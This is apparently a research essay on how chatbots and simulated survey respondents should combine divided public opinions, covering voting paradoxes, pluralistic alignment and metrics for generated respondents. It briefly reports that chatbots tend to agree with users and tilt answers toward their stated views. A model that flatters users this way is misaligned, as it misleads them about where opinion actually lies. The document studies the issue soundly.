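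To find out whether the paradox has occurred, the developer needs to know how each person voted on all the rules. Simulating voters by generating their answers to each question independently would again be misleading. With a 60% majority on each of three questions, about 65% of the simulated voters would be on the winning side at least twice, compared with two of the five people (40%) in the example.

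One remedy stays fairly close to the majorities. In *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023) count a person as supporting a package if they agree with more than half of it and opposing it if they disagree with more than half. They prove that some package always has at least as many supporters as opponents while following the majority on more than half of the questions, which means at least six out of ten.

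In the five-voter example, dropping the last rule is enough to win majority support. Four of the five people agree with YYN on two questions each, so its support is 4–1, compared with 2–3 for YYY. But the company has to overrule the 3–2 majority for the last rule, which reduces the total number of agreements from nine to eight. Whether YYN is an improvement depends on whether we should count matching answers or supporters.

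### When disagreements can't simply be added up

The total number of disagreements is a sensible measure only if every disagreement is equally bad. Suppose 60 people mildly want a chatbot to make jokes, and 40 people oppose jokes but care three times as much. Siding with the majority leaves 40 disagreements instead of 60, but those 40 matter as much as 120 mild ones.

If everyone agreed on how important each question was, the majority package would still have the lowest weighted total, because the same weight would apply to both sides of a question. Baharav and colleagues show that with shared weights, some package always follows the majority on questions carrying more than half of the total weight and does not lose to its opposite. But when voters have as few as two different sets of weights, they construct cases in which every package that does not lose to its opposite is arbitrarily far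 from the majority's answers. Asking people how much each question matters to them would at least reveal these differences. Smartvote, a website that matches voters with parties and candidates, already does something like this.

The total also assumes that people's preferences are *separable*, meaning that what they want on one question doesn't depend on what happens on the others. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) gives the example of someone who wants ham on a pizza only if it already has pineapple. She has no clear way to vote on ham before she knows the result for pineapple.

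Xia, Lang and Ying, in *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes*, describe five people deciding whether to build a swimming pool and a tennis court. The same example works for a chatbot. Suppose five people vote on whether it should add a warning when someone asks about a medicine, and on whether it should refer the person to a pharmacist. Two people like the warning alone best, and two like the referral alone best. All four prefer either one alone to neither, and neither to both. The fifth person wants both. If each person votes for the parts of their favourite combination, the warning and the referral each pass 3–2, and four of the five get the outcome they like least.

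This is still the package that disagrees with the fewest recorded votes (four out of ten). Even the full joint distribution of yes/no answers would not reveal the problem, because five other people could give exactly the same answers and regard having both as a minor nuisance. Correlation describes how answers vary from person to person, whereas separability concerns how one person's wishes on different questions affect each other. To measure separability, a survey has to ask about combinations directly.

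Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that when some voters' preferences on one issue depend on the outcome of another, voting on each issue separately can fail to produce a package that would beat all the others. It can even produce a package that would lose to every other one, or one that every voter ranks last. Lacy and Niou also present a real example of such a paradox from a vote on the internet.

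They find that voting on the questions one at a time, with each result known before the next vote, prevents the very worst outcomes. If the five people vote on the warning first, it passes, and the four who don't want both can then reject the referral. But if they vote on the referral first, they end up with the referral alone, so whoever sets the order has some control over the result. Sequential voting also works less well when people vote tactically. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011), in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, prove that if voters know each other's preferences and plan ahead, the winner can be near the bottom of everybody's ranking, and changing the order does not always prevent this.

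It is hard to know how often this matters. Xia and colleagues argue that separable preferences are unlikely in practice, partly because they are a tiny proportion of all possible preferences. That is weak evidence, since people don't pick their preferences at random. A person's view on whether a chatbot should make jokes probably has little to do with their view on whether it should store conversations. Rules that add something to the same reply are more likely to interact, so a developer could ask people to judge whole example replies.

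### Majorities that contradict each other

In all the cases so far, the chatbot could follow the rules that the majorities chose, but sometimes it can't. Suppose a reply has room for only two of three things: sources, a worked example and a list of caveats. If three people each choose a different pair, every item wins 2–1, so the majorities demand all three. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) discusses a case of this form, in which every voter accepts two proposals but the combined result accepts all three, which is unfeasible.

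The contradiction can also be purely logical. Suppose everyone agrees that a chatbot should give medical advice (r) exactly when its advice is accurate (p) and users understand it (q).

| | p: accurate? | q: understood? | r: give advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cara | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each person's answers are consistent, the majority's are not, because anyone who accepts both p and q has to accept r. This is called the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts with several judges. The judges might find by majority vote that there was a valid contract and that the defendant's conduct breached it, but also that the defendant was not liable.

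Calling a set of rules contradictory is a stronger criticism than calling it unpopular. The paradox of multiple elections involved only an unpopular result. Anscombe's paradox doesn't involve a contradiction either, since YYY was a workable set of rules that most people disliked.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that replacing majority rule with a cleverer formula does not solve the problem. They consider two or more people who judge a set of propositions that includes at least p, q, "p and q" and "not both p and q". Everyone's judgements are complete (they accept each proposition or its negation), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept any proposition in the set that follows from those they accept). A procedure turns these judgements into one set for the group. List and Pettit set three conditions for it:

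- *Universal domain*: it works for every combination of such judgements that the members might hold.
- *Anonymity*: the result doesn't change if members swap their sets of judgements.
- *Systematicity*: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

Their theorem is that no procedure meeting all three conditions always produces group judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

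Two of Ann, Ben and Cara accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both". Under anonymity and systematicity, propositions with equal support must get the same verdict, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to accept "p and q", which implies p, even though it rejected p. List and Pettit extend the argument to any larger odd-sized group by adding pairs of people with opposite judgements. In an even-sized group, "p and q" and its negation can have equal support, so the group has to accept both or neither.

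### Ways out of the contradiction

A group that wants consistent rules has to give up one of these requirements, and the main options can lead to different results. Suppose 100 people accept the same principle about medical advice. Twenty of them answer yes to p, q and r, 42 answer yes only to p, and 38 answer yes only to q. Majorities then accept p (62 people) and q (58 people), but 80 people reject r.

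| Method | Result for p, q, r | Disagreements with voters (out of 300 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate majorities | YYN (contradictory) | 100 |
| Vote on p and q, then infer r | YYY | 160 |
| Vote on whole packages | YNN | 116 |
| Choose the nearest consistent package | YNN | 116 |

Voting only on the premises, p and q, lets the group give reasons for its decision. In this example, though, it overrules 80 people on the only question that directly affects what the chatbot does. In an even starker case from List and Pettit, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each of the three premises (that the danger is serious, that the device works and that the loss of pay is bearable) wins 2–1, but all three workers reject the sacrifice because each doubts one premise. Voting on the premises would impose the sacrifice on them anyway. People may also disagree about which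 propositions are the premises. Someone who is sure that a chatbot shouldn't give medical advice could treat that as a premise and conclude that its advice must be inaccurate or hard to understand.

Voting on whole packages guarantees a consistent result if the ballot lists only consistent packages. It works for a handful of questions, but ten unconnected rules allow 1,024 packages. Xia and colleagues point out that ranking so many is impractical, while asking only for favourites can spread the votes so thinly that hardly any package gets more than one. A shortlist helps, but gives a lot of power to whoever writes it. Package votes can also pass measures that most people oppose, a danger named in the title of *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*. Anscombe's five voters would choose NNN over YYY, repealing three rules that each had majority support.

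Choosing the consistent package nearest to the majority's answers preserves as much as possible of the argument from least disagreement. One version, Slater's rule, picks the consistent package that differs from the majority's answers on the fewest questions, as Constantinescu and Wattenhofer explain. Here it produces a three-way tie, because YYY, YNN and NYN each differ from YYN on one question. Counting voters as well as questions breaks the tie. Reversing the majority on q adds 16 disagreements, reversing it on p adds 24, and reversing it on r adds 60, so the group reverses its verdict on q. Nobody has to decide in advance which propositions are premises, but the group ends up declaring that users don't understand the advice, against the view of 58 people, because that vote was the closest. Someone also has to write down every logical connection between the rules before the method can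 detect a contradiction.

A group can also leave some questions open. List and Pettit report that if there are k propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one, a group that accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its voters support will never contradict itself. For p, q and r, the threshold is two thirds. The 100 voters would reject r and leave p and q undecided, and that is enough for the developer to write the rule about medical advice. For ten connected propositions, however, the threshold rises to 90%, and most contested questions would stay open. The company's staff could settle the rest, but this would give their own opinions more weight than other people's.

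Majority answers need not conflict if voters happen to line up in the right way. List and Pettit describe a public whose members can stand in a row so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is at one end and everyone who says no is at the other. If their number is odd, the person in the middle agrees with the majority on every question, so the majority's answers are as consistent as that person's. Real publics are unlikely to be so orderly. In such a row, two questions that both split 50/50 would need a correlation of 1 or −1, but Baldassarri and Gelman found an average correlation of only 0.15 between American political issues.

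## When does a user of an AI system meet the problem?

A company might vote on its rules once, before anybody uses the chatbot. The people who use it see only its replies. Whether those replies combine opinions in a way that almost nobody does depends partly on how the developer wants the system to handle disagreement. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a proposal for AI systems that serve people with different values, define three options:

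- *Overton behaviour*: the reply to a query sets out every reasonable answer. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. (The name comes from the Overton window, a political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.)
- *Steerable behaviour*: given a query and a perspective, such as a culture, a philosophical school or a value, the system gives a reply that is consistent with that perspective or follows from it.
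- *Distributional behaviour*: for a given query, the system is as likely to give each answer as the members of a chosen population are.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the three kinds of behaviour with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A system with Overton behaviour would cover broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change. A system steered towards access for people with limited mobility would argue from that priority. If the population splits 50%, 30% and 20% across the three positions, a system with distributional behaviour would give each position in the same share of its replies.

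All three definitions deal with one query at a time. Wu and Bodhwani write the distributional one as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is a question, y an answer and g the population, and the two sides are the probabilities for the model and for humans. A system can satisfy this for every question without any limit on which answers it gives together. In principle, x could be a list of ten questions and y a complete answer profile, and the formula would then cover the joint distribution. But researchers typically score one question at a time.

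For example, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) predict how a country divides on a question in *Demographic Pluralism* by having a model generate several viewpoints within each demographic group. Their method chooses new groups and generates new viewpoints for each question, so a viewpoint on vaccines isn't linked to any viewpoint on immigration. It also estimates the size of each group by multiplying the shares for education, religion and other characteristics as if they were unrelated. Wu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't give the true share of people with each combination.

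### Three ways to draw an answer

Suppose a city is considering more car-free streets, higher parking charges, and a bus lane in place of a car lane. Its residents form two equal camps like those in the earlier model, one for all three proposals and one against, with a loyalty of 0.9. Each proposal splits opinion 50/50, but 73% of residents give the same answer to all three (0.9³ + 0.1³).

A developer could match these splits in at least three ways:

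- *Fresh draws*: the system draws a new answer from the split for every question.
- *One profile per conversation*: the system draws one resident's complete answer profile when a conversation starts and keeps to it until the conversation ends.
- *One profile per user*: the system draws a profile when someone opens an account and keeps to it permanently.

Dana, who lives in the city, asks the chatbot on Monday whether she should support the car-free streets and the parking charges. On Tuesday she starts a new conversation and asks about the bus lane. The table shows how likely all three answers are to match (all yes or all no), and how likely she is to get the same answer about the car-free streets if she asks again on Tuesday.

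| | Monday's two answers match | All three answers match | Repeated question gets the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| One profile per conversation | 82% | 41% | 50% |
| One profile per user | 82% | 73% | 100% |

If the chatbot draws each answer separately, Dana has a 75% chance of getting a mixture of yes and no answers, although only 27% of residents hold such a mixture of opinions. The chatbot might tell her to support car-free streets because cars spoil the centre, and then to oppose parking charges because people need to drive there. Drawing one profile per conversation prevents this within Monday's conversation, but Tuesday's conversation uses a new, independent draw, so its answers may conflict with Monday's.

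The system could choose its answers one at a time instead of choosing the whole profile in advance. It could draw a yes on car-free streets with probability 0.5, then, after a yes, draw a yes on parking charges with probability 0.82, and after two yeses, a yes on the bus lane with probability 0.89. This produces the same profiles, but the last two figures come from the joint distribution, so a developer who has only the splits can't calculate them.

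Under all three schemes, the chatbot says yes to each proposal half of the time. A developer who checks the logs question by question therefore can't tell which scheme is running. To tell them apart, the developer would have to link the replies within each conversation, and then the conversations of each user.

It isn't obvious that consistency is always better. If Dana asked three strangers one question each, she wouldn't expect their answers to fit together. Fresh draws are similar, except that nothing shows her the speaker has changed. Keeping one profile per user removes the contradictions, but Dana's chatbot might then oppose every proposal for as long as she keeps her account, while her neighbour's supports them all without her knowing.

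### Models that can't draw

All three schemes assume that the system can vary its answers in the right proportions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, mostly can't do this. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, six invented distributions and made 200 calls for each, asking for one answer per call. For every distribution, the model gave the same answer in over 94% of the calls. When they told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times.

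On real survey questions, the problem was less extreme. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 20 Pew questions as each of five described people, and repeated each of the 100 combinations 50 times. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 combinations, and gave one answer more than 90% of the time for 80. A real person would mostly repeat their answer too, but each description contained only six characteristics, such as age, education and party, and real people who share all six still disagree with each other.

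Changing the model's settings doesn't help much. Chatbots choose each word at random from a list of candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how likely the unlikely candidates are to be chosen. In the 70/30 example, the odds in favour of GPT-4o's more likely answer were about 2.5 million to one. Reducing those odds to 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's maximum is 2.

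The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant seems to make the problem worse. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, a model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The model's average total variation distance from the target distributions rose from 0.24 before the assistant training to 0.44 after it.

Some later models vary their answers more. On the same six distributions, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer in 46% to 95% of calls, depending on the distribution, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in at least 90% of calls on every distribution. But varied answers can still come in the wrong proportions. In *UnpredictaBench*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) asked models for 100 draws on each of 448 problems and checked the draws with a fairly lenient statistical test. GPT-5.4 passed on 15% of the problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5%, and no model on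 more than 40%. Newer models may do better.

If a model always answers each question the same way, the choice between the three schemes makes no difference. Every user sees the same profile in every conversation, so the answers don't vary and can't be correlated. The splits on individual questions are already wrong, and the developer has to fix those first.

Models can describe distributions that they can't draw from, so a developer could partly fix the problem by getting the percentages from the model and having ordinary software make the draw. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the percentage of Americans giving each answer to 100 Pew questions. Its estimates were on average 0.22 from the real splits, compared with 0.46 when they pooled the answers of 100 described people. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of the 11 models tested failed on all 15 distributions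 when asked for one draw at a time, and the paper also concludes that applications needing reliable proportions require outside tools.

But if the software fixes the splits by drawing each answer separately, it is sampling independently, and Dana would again have a 75% chance of hearing a mixture. To avoid that, the software has to draw a complete profile and give it to the model, so someone has to know how common each profile is. Jang and colleagues asked for percentages one question at a time, so their results don't show whether a model could supply that information.

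Letting the model see its earlier draws doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro draw a sequence of digits with all its previous draws in view. The overall proportions improved, but the model tended to move away from the digit it had just given. If it did the same with opinions, one answer would affect the next for reasons unrelated to what people believe. Gu and colleagues did find that leading models can turn an externally supplied random number into a draw from a stated distribution, at least when the conversion is simple.

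### Lists of positions

A system with Overton behaviour doesn't need to draw anything, because it puts all the reasonable positions in one reply. This can make a marginal view look as popular as a common one, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each position has. A reply to Dana might then read:

> Residents are evenly split on each of three measures: more car-free streets, higher parking charges and the bus lane.

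This is accurate for her city. It would be just as accurate for a city where the three opinions had nothing to do with each other, so Dana can't tell whether her neighbours are having one argument or three. A reply organised by whole outlooks would tell her:

> Just over a third of residents support all three proposals, and just over a third oppose all three. The rest, a little over a quarter, support some and oppose others.

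It could then give the main reasons for each outlook. This would help Dana if, for instance, she wanted to propose a compromise. Half of the city opposes the parking charges, but most of those people also oppose the other two proposals, so dropping the charges alone might not satisfy them.

Describing residents by outlook can also mislead. If loyalty to the camps were 0.65 instead of 0.9, only 32% of residents would give the same answer to all three questions, and a reply that described only two camps would leave out most of the city. Since clustering methods find groups whether or not a population has any, the reply should at least say how many people don't fit them. Adding detail also has drawbacks. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* notes that adding one group's perspective to a reply can lower another group's approval of it, and that longer replies are harder to read.

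Existing tests of Overton behaviour give developers little reason to organise replies by outlook. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked 1,208 Americans about 60 questions and measured how many of the opinion groups on each question a model's reply represented. As *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the benchmark forms these groups separately for each question, then averages the scores. It does not link a person's group on one question to their group on the next.

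*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* describes a test that breaks each person's written answer into separate claims. The test counts how many claims a model's reply covers, so the score doesn't depend on which claims came from the same person.

Still, leaving out views on a single question may be a more urgent fault than missing the connections between questions. The eight models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested scored only 0.35 to 0.41 on average, where 1 would mean representing every group. A reply that omits most of the views on one question can't show how those views relate to views on other questions.

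### The member who agrees with every majority

For steerable behaviour, the obvious method is to look up what most members of a group think on each question and give those answers. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to answer as a typical member of a political party. On each of ten questions, 65% of the party's members hold the majority position, and their answers to different questions are unrelated. The share who hold all ten majority positions is

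0.65¹⁰ ≈ 1.3%

The average member holds 6.5 of the majority positions, and about three quarters of members disagree with the majority on at least three questions. The chatbot would therefore be imitating someone who agrees with the majority far more often than almost anyone in the party does.

Although rare, this is still the most common profile in the party. With 1,024 possible profiles, even the most common one is a poor guide to the typical member. If the members' answers were correlated, the share holding all ten majority positions could be anywhere from none to 65%.

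Checking the replies one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, since most members of the group would agree with each reply. Sorensen and colleagues warn that defining a perspective too broadly can hide differences among the people it is meant to represent. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic labels to define whose answers count as the standard, without assuming that the group has one official viewpoint.

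Some perspectives have an official version. If a user asks for a party's manifesto or for Kant's ethics, the text or the theory determines which positions go together, regardless of how many people accept them all. If the user asks for the views of a typical party member, the system needs to know which answers real members give together. It could use one member's actual answers, as long as it told the user that other members think differently.

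Getting the population's splits right doesn't guarantee good steering either. Wu and Bodhwani describe two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still gives the correct total of 50%. This is the same problem as in the tables at the start, with group membership in place of one question. The correlation between belonging to the first group and preferring A is 0.6 among the people and −0.6 in the model.

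### If most people ask only one question

A user who asks a chatbot one question and leaves doesn't meet the problem, because there is no second answer for the first to clash with. For that user, the three ways of drawing answers are identical. If most people use chatbots this way, one could object that the problem hardly matters.

The objection holds for simple factual questions about public opinion. If Dana wants to know how many residents support higher parking charges, one accurate split fully answers her question. The objection also holds for a single question that calls for a single position, but in that case distributional behaviour does little for her. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) points out that tests judge a system by its whole set of possible replies, whereas a user sees one reply at a time. Dana would hear either a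 yes or a no, and might never learn that half of the city disagrees.

Long conversations are different. If Dana's city had five such proposals, 59% of residents would answer all five the same way, but only 6% of conversations would if the chatbot drew each answer afresh. In real conversations, chatbots also tend to agree with whoever is using them. In the test based on separate claims, models covered fewer views once a user had revealed their own. If Dana mentions that she cycles to work, the chatbot may lean towards all five proposals. Its answers would then fit together, but only because they followed her views, so consistency within a conversation is not good evidence that a system has captured how the public's opinions go together.

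Even a single question can require an AI system to take several positions. Suppose someone asks whether their father, who has early dementia, should go on living alone. A good answer depends on how much weight to give his independence, his safety, the family's duties and the cost. If the system set each weight separately, its answer could put his independence first in one paragraph and rule out every risk to him in the next.

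Some evidence suggests that models lose combinations within single replies, although it comes from book reviews. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) treats a perspective as the combination of points that a review makes. The models' reviews adequately represented the individual points, but with default settings they covered only 29% to 43% of the perspectives on an average book, compared with 98% for human reviews. The models' reviews often fell into one or two perspectives. Independent sampling would have done nearly the opposite, scattering the points into too many combinations.

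An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, may make hundreds of decisions after one request. Suppose a forum uses an agent to remove offensive posts, and its members are split 60/40 over whether a certain joke is acceptable. If the agent draws a new opinion for each post in those proportions, it will treat two identical posts differently 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), while a moderator with a settled view would treat them alike. Keeping to one randomly chosen profile would fix this, but that profile's outlook would then govern the whole forum. The same applies if the developer trains several reward functions, which score an agent's actions, and picks one at random. Sorensen and colleagues think distributional behaviour may be undesirable where a system needs tight control, and moderation looks like such a case.

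Some agents do need to make a fresh, independent choice each time, because any pattern would help an attacker. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to protect four servers by inspecting one at random on each request. If the choices were truly random, an attacker who had studied them would succeed 75% of the time. The models chose some servers so much more often than others that the attacker would have succeeded between 97% and 99.9% of the time.

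The objection fails completely for simulated publics, because every generated respondent answers the whole questionnaire. Sorensen and colleagues name simulating populations and piloting surveys as main uses of distributional behaviour, but matching each question's split is not enough for either. Huang and colleagues train one model to predict how answers to each question split and another to produce plausible combinations of answers. They then adjust how often each combination appears so that the answers match the predicted splits.

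## How can generated respondents be compared with real ones?

Researchers who generate respondents usually check them by comparing splits. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine language models with the American public, and with 60 groups within it, on 1,498 questions from Pew surveys. Their score is

alignment = average over all questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

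where N is the number of answer options and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement along the answer scale that would turn one split into the other. Suppose everyone in a survey answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67, while a model that always answers "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) report in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* that Durmus and colleagues (2024) made the same kind of comparison across more than 60 countries using the Jensen–Shannon distance. This distance also runs from 0 to 1 but ignores the order of the answers.

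Such scores don't measure how each respondent's answers go together. Suppose a survey is a spreadsheet with a row for each respondent and a column for each question. If someone shuffles every column separately, each row will mix answers from different people, much as independent sampling would. But the split on each question stays the same, so the shuffled survey gets a perfect score when compared with the original.

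Santurkar and colleagues measured the probability that a model assigned to each answer option, one question at a time, so they had no complete simulated respondents to check. They did look for one kind of consistency across topics, and found that some generally liberal models leaned conservative on religion. That finding describes a model's average position, not how its answers would combine in a simulated public. They also warned developers against treating their scores as a benchmark to optimise.

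Other researchers describe a real person to a model and count how many of its answers match that person's own. Shuffling the columns would usually lower this score, but a good score still doesn't guarantee the right connections. Suppose a model gets 80% of answers right on yes/no questions that split 50/50, and its mistakes are random. Every correlation then shrinks to 36% of its true size ((2 × 0.8 − 1)²), so a correlation of 0.50 among the real people becomes 0.18 among their simulated versions. (People also change some of their own answers when asked again, which limits how accurate any model can be.)

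### Correlations between group averages

Williams and colleagues designed a test for the connections that splits leave out. They used the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, political and religious attitudes, and picked out ten overlapping groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, and people from Germany, the United States, Latin America and the Middle East. Their method has three steps:

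1. Calculate each group's average answer to each question, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Call this A(q, g) for question q and group g.
2. For each pair of questions i and j, calculate C(i, j), the correlation between A(i, g) and A(j, g) across the ten groups.
3. Do the same for the model's answers, then calculate ρ, the correlation between the human and the model values of C over all pairs of questions.

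A ρ of 1 would mean the model reproduces the whole pattern of strong, weak and negative connections. Williams and colleagues excluded 18 questions whose answers have no natural order, which left 175 questions and 15,225 pairs.

They tried two ways of making Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, answer like members of each group. One was *persona prompting*, which means describing a person to the model and instructing it to answer as that person. Each description was a single phrase, such as "a person that identifies as female". The other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model that its developers had fine-tuned (trained further) on Reddit forums such as AskAGerman and AskConservatives. The error in the last column is the typical difference between a human correlation and the model's.

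| | Average distance from human splits | ρ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.198 | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Persona prompting | 0.219 | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Human averages, shuffled between groups | – | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| One half of the human data against the other | – | 0.999 | 0.006 |

The fine-tuned model was closer to the human splits, but its pattern of correlations was further from the human one, so choosing between the two methods by their splits would have meant picking the one with the worse pattern. The difference in pattern is modest, though, and the fine-tuned model does better in the last column, which measures the size of the correlations as well as their pattern. Both methods were much closer to the shuffled data than to the second half of the survey. When Williams and colleagues combined the questions into 12 broad topics, persona prompting improved to 0.240 and OpinionGPT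 fell to −0.018.

These low scores are weak evidence about larger models. Reversing the order of the answer options moved Phi-3's average answer by about 0.2 on the 0–1 scale. Williams and colleagues used both orders equally to limit this effect, but a model this sensitive to option order may be a poor guide to how Germans differ from Americans.

### Why group averages aren't enough

The score also has a limitation that a better model wouldn't remove. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling the answers to each question among the members of each group doesn't change it. Shuffling leaves the group's average answer to every question the same, and ρ is calculated from correlations that depend only on those averages. If we shuffle the human data this way and compare it with the original, ρ is exactly 1, although nearly every respondent now has a mixture of other people's opinions.

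Group averages can even be positively correlated when individual answers are negatively correlated. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of the first and 40% of the second say yes to each of two questions. The group averages are perfectly correlated, but the people who say yes to the first question might mostly say no to the second. If as few people say yes to both as the Fréchet bounds allow, 20% of the first group and nobody in the second do so, and the correlation across all the individuals is −0.6.

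Averages also tend to be much more strongly correlated than individuals' answers, because most of the variation between individuals cancels out. The table's shuffled row has an error of 0.849. Shuffling ten averages produces correlations that centre on zero with a standard deviation of one third, so this error implies that the human correlations were typically about 0.78 in size. Baldassarri and Gelman found an average correlation of 0.15 for individual Americans. They used different questions, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

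Kumagae and Kaneko also tested the score on artificial respondents, sampling each answer independently from the correct split for that question within each of several hundred American groups. These respondents scored 0.994 on the World Values Survey, where two halves of the human data scored 0.995. Meta's Llama 3.3 scored only 0.67 on the same groups. The score therefore shows whether a model reproduces the differences between groups, but not whether any single member of a group is believable.

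Williams and colleagues had little choice but to use averages, because they generated each answer separately and so had no complete respondents. They acknowledge that this loses information, and suggest generating each answer based on the earlier ones. Correlations could then be calculated from individual respondents.

### Correlations between individuals

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, took that approach. He put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small models, each time as one long conversation, and treated every repetition of the conversation as a respondent. With R(i, j) for the correlation between the answers to questions i and j across respondents, his *self-correlation distance* is

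distance = √ Σ (R_model(i, j) − R_human(i, j))²

where the sum covers all pairs of questions. Leaving out R_human gives the overall strength of the model's own correlations. The published figures are much smaller than these formulas would give for 143 questions, so Libovický presumably rescaled them, and they are useful only for comparison with each other. The table shows three of his results beside the difference between British and American respondents. In two of the three, the model had to explain its reasoning before choosing a number.

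| Compared with Americans | Squared difference in average answers | Strength of correlations (Americans: 1.66) | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| British respondents | 0.009 | 1.54 | 0.79 |
| Mistral, with reasoning | 0.022 | 2.80 | 1.62 |
| LLaMA 3, with reasoning | 0.059 | 1.70 | 1.29 |
| Qwen 2.5, number only | 0.074 | 3.33 | 2.13 |

Mistral came closest to the American averages, but its answers were far too consistent. LLaMA 3 matched the averages less closely and the correlations better. This resembles the reversal that Williams and colleagues found, but it doesn't hold for every model. Across all the languages and countries that Libovický tried, closer averages went with worse correlations for Mistral and LLaMA 3, but with slightly better correlations for the other two models.

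By this formula, respondents whose answers were uncorrelated would be at most 1.66 from the Americans, which is the full strength of the American correlations. Mistral was therefore hardly better than sampling each answer independently, and Qwen was worse, because the formula also counts correlations that are too strong or in the wrong places as errors.

The distance between any two of Libovický's six countries was between 0.64 and 0.95, and he concludes that every model was further from people than people of different countries were from each other. This holds when he compares the models with Americans, but LLaMA 3 came within 0.89 of the Chinese respondents in one set-up. The Chinese respondents' answers were more loosely connected, with a strength of 1.13, so a model can get close to them more easily.

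The excess consistency may not come from what the models have learned about people. Each model could see its earlier answers, so if it started a conversation with high numbers and kept giving them, many of its answers would correlate for that reason alone. Libovický also gave the models no personas, so the conversations didn't represent different people.

Shuffling the columns would remove the correlations between answers, so this distance can detect scrambled combinations. But it covers only two questions at a time and describes the respondents as a group. A large distance shows that something is wrong, but not which people are missing or which generated respondents are implausible.

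### Distance to the nearest respondent

Kumagae and Kaneko published a measure in October 2026 that compares complete answer profiles rather than correlations. It starts from the distance between two respondents, which is the average of their distances on each question they both answered. On a question with ordered answers, the distance is the gap between the two answers divided by the length of the scale. On other questions, it is 0 if the answers are the same and 1 if they differ. If all the questions are yes/no, the average is the share of questions on which the two respondents disagree.

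For each human respondent, Kumagae and Kaneko find the nearest generated respondent. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, which is the distance that only the worst-covered 5% of people exceed. Long questionnaires make everyone further apart, so they divide by the same figure for distances between humans. The *respondent coverage gap* is

coverage gap = D95(human to nearest generated) / D95(human to nearest other human)

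where D95 stands for the 95th percentile. The *off-support ratio* starts from the generated respondents instead:

off-support ratio = D95(generated to nearest human) / D95(human to nearest other human)

The coverage gap and the off-support ratio are both close to 1 if the generated respondents are as good as a new sample of people. A coverage gap above 1 means that some real people have no generated respondent as close to them as another real person would be. An off-support ratio above 1 means that some generated respondents are unusually far from any real person. If the coverage gap is above 1 and the off-support ratio is below 1, the generated respondents are clustered around typical people and don't represent the others, which Kumagae and Kaneko call contraction.

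For example, in a sample of 100 members of the loyal public from the two-camp model, about 96% differ from someone else in the sample on at most one of the ten answers, so the denominator is 0.1. If we sample 100 respondents independently, only 66% of people have a generated counterpart that close. We have to allow two differing answers to include 95% of people, so the coverage gap is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. In the other direction, we have to allow three differing answers to include 95% of the generated respondents, so the off-support ratio is 0.3 / 0.1 = 3.

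### Six models against three simple statistical methods

To test real models, Kumagae and Kaneko drew 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies. They sorted the human respondents into groups by up to eight characteristics, such as sex, age and income, and kept only groups with at least 100 people. Each of six models then generated 100 respondents per group, for 730 groups in one survey and 603 in the other. The models answered one question at a time, and each prompt included up to three of the respondent's earlier answers.

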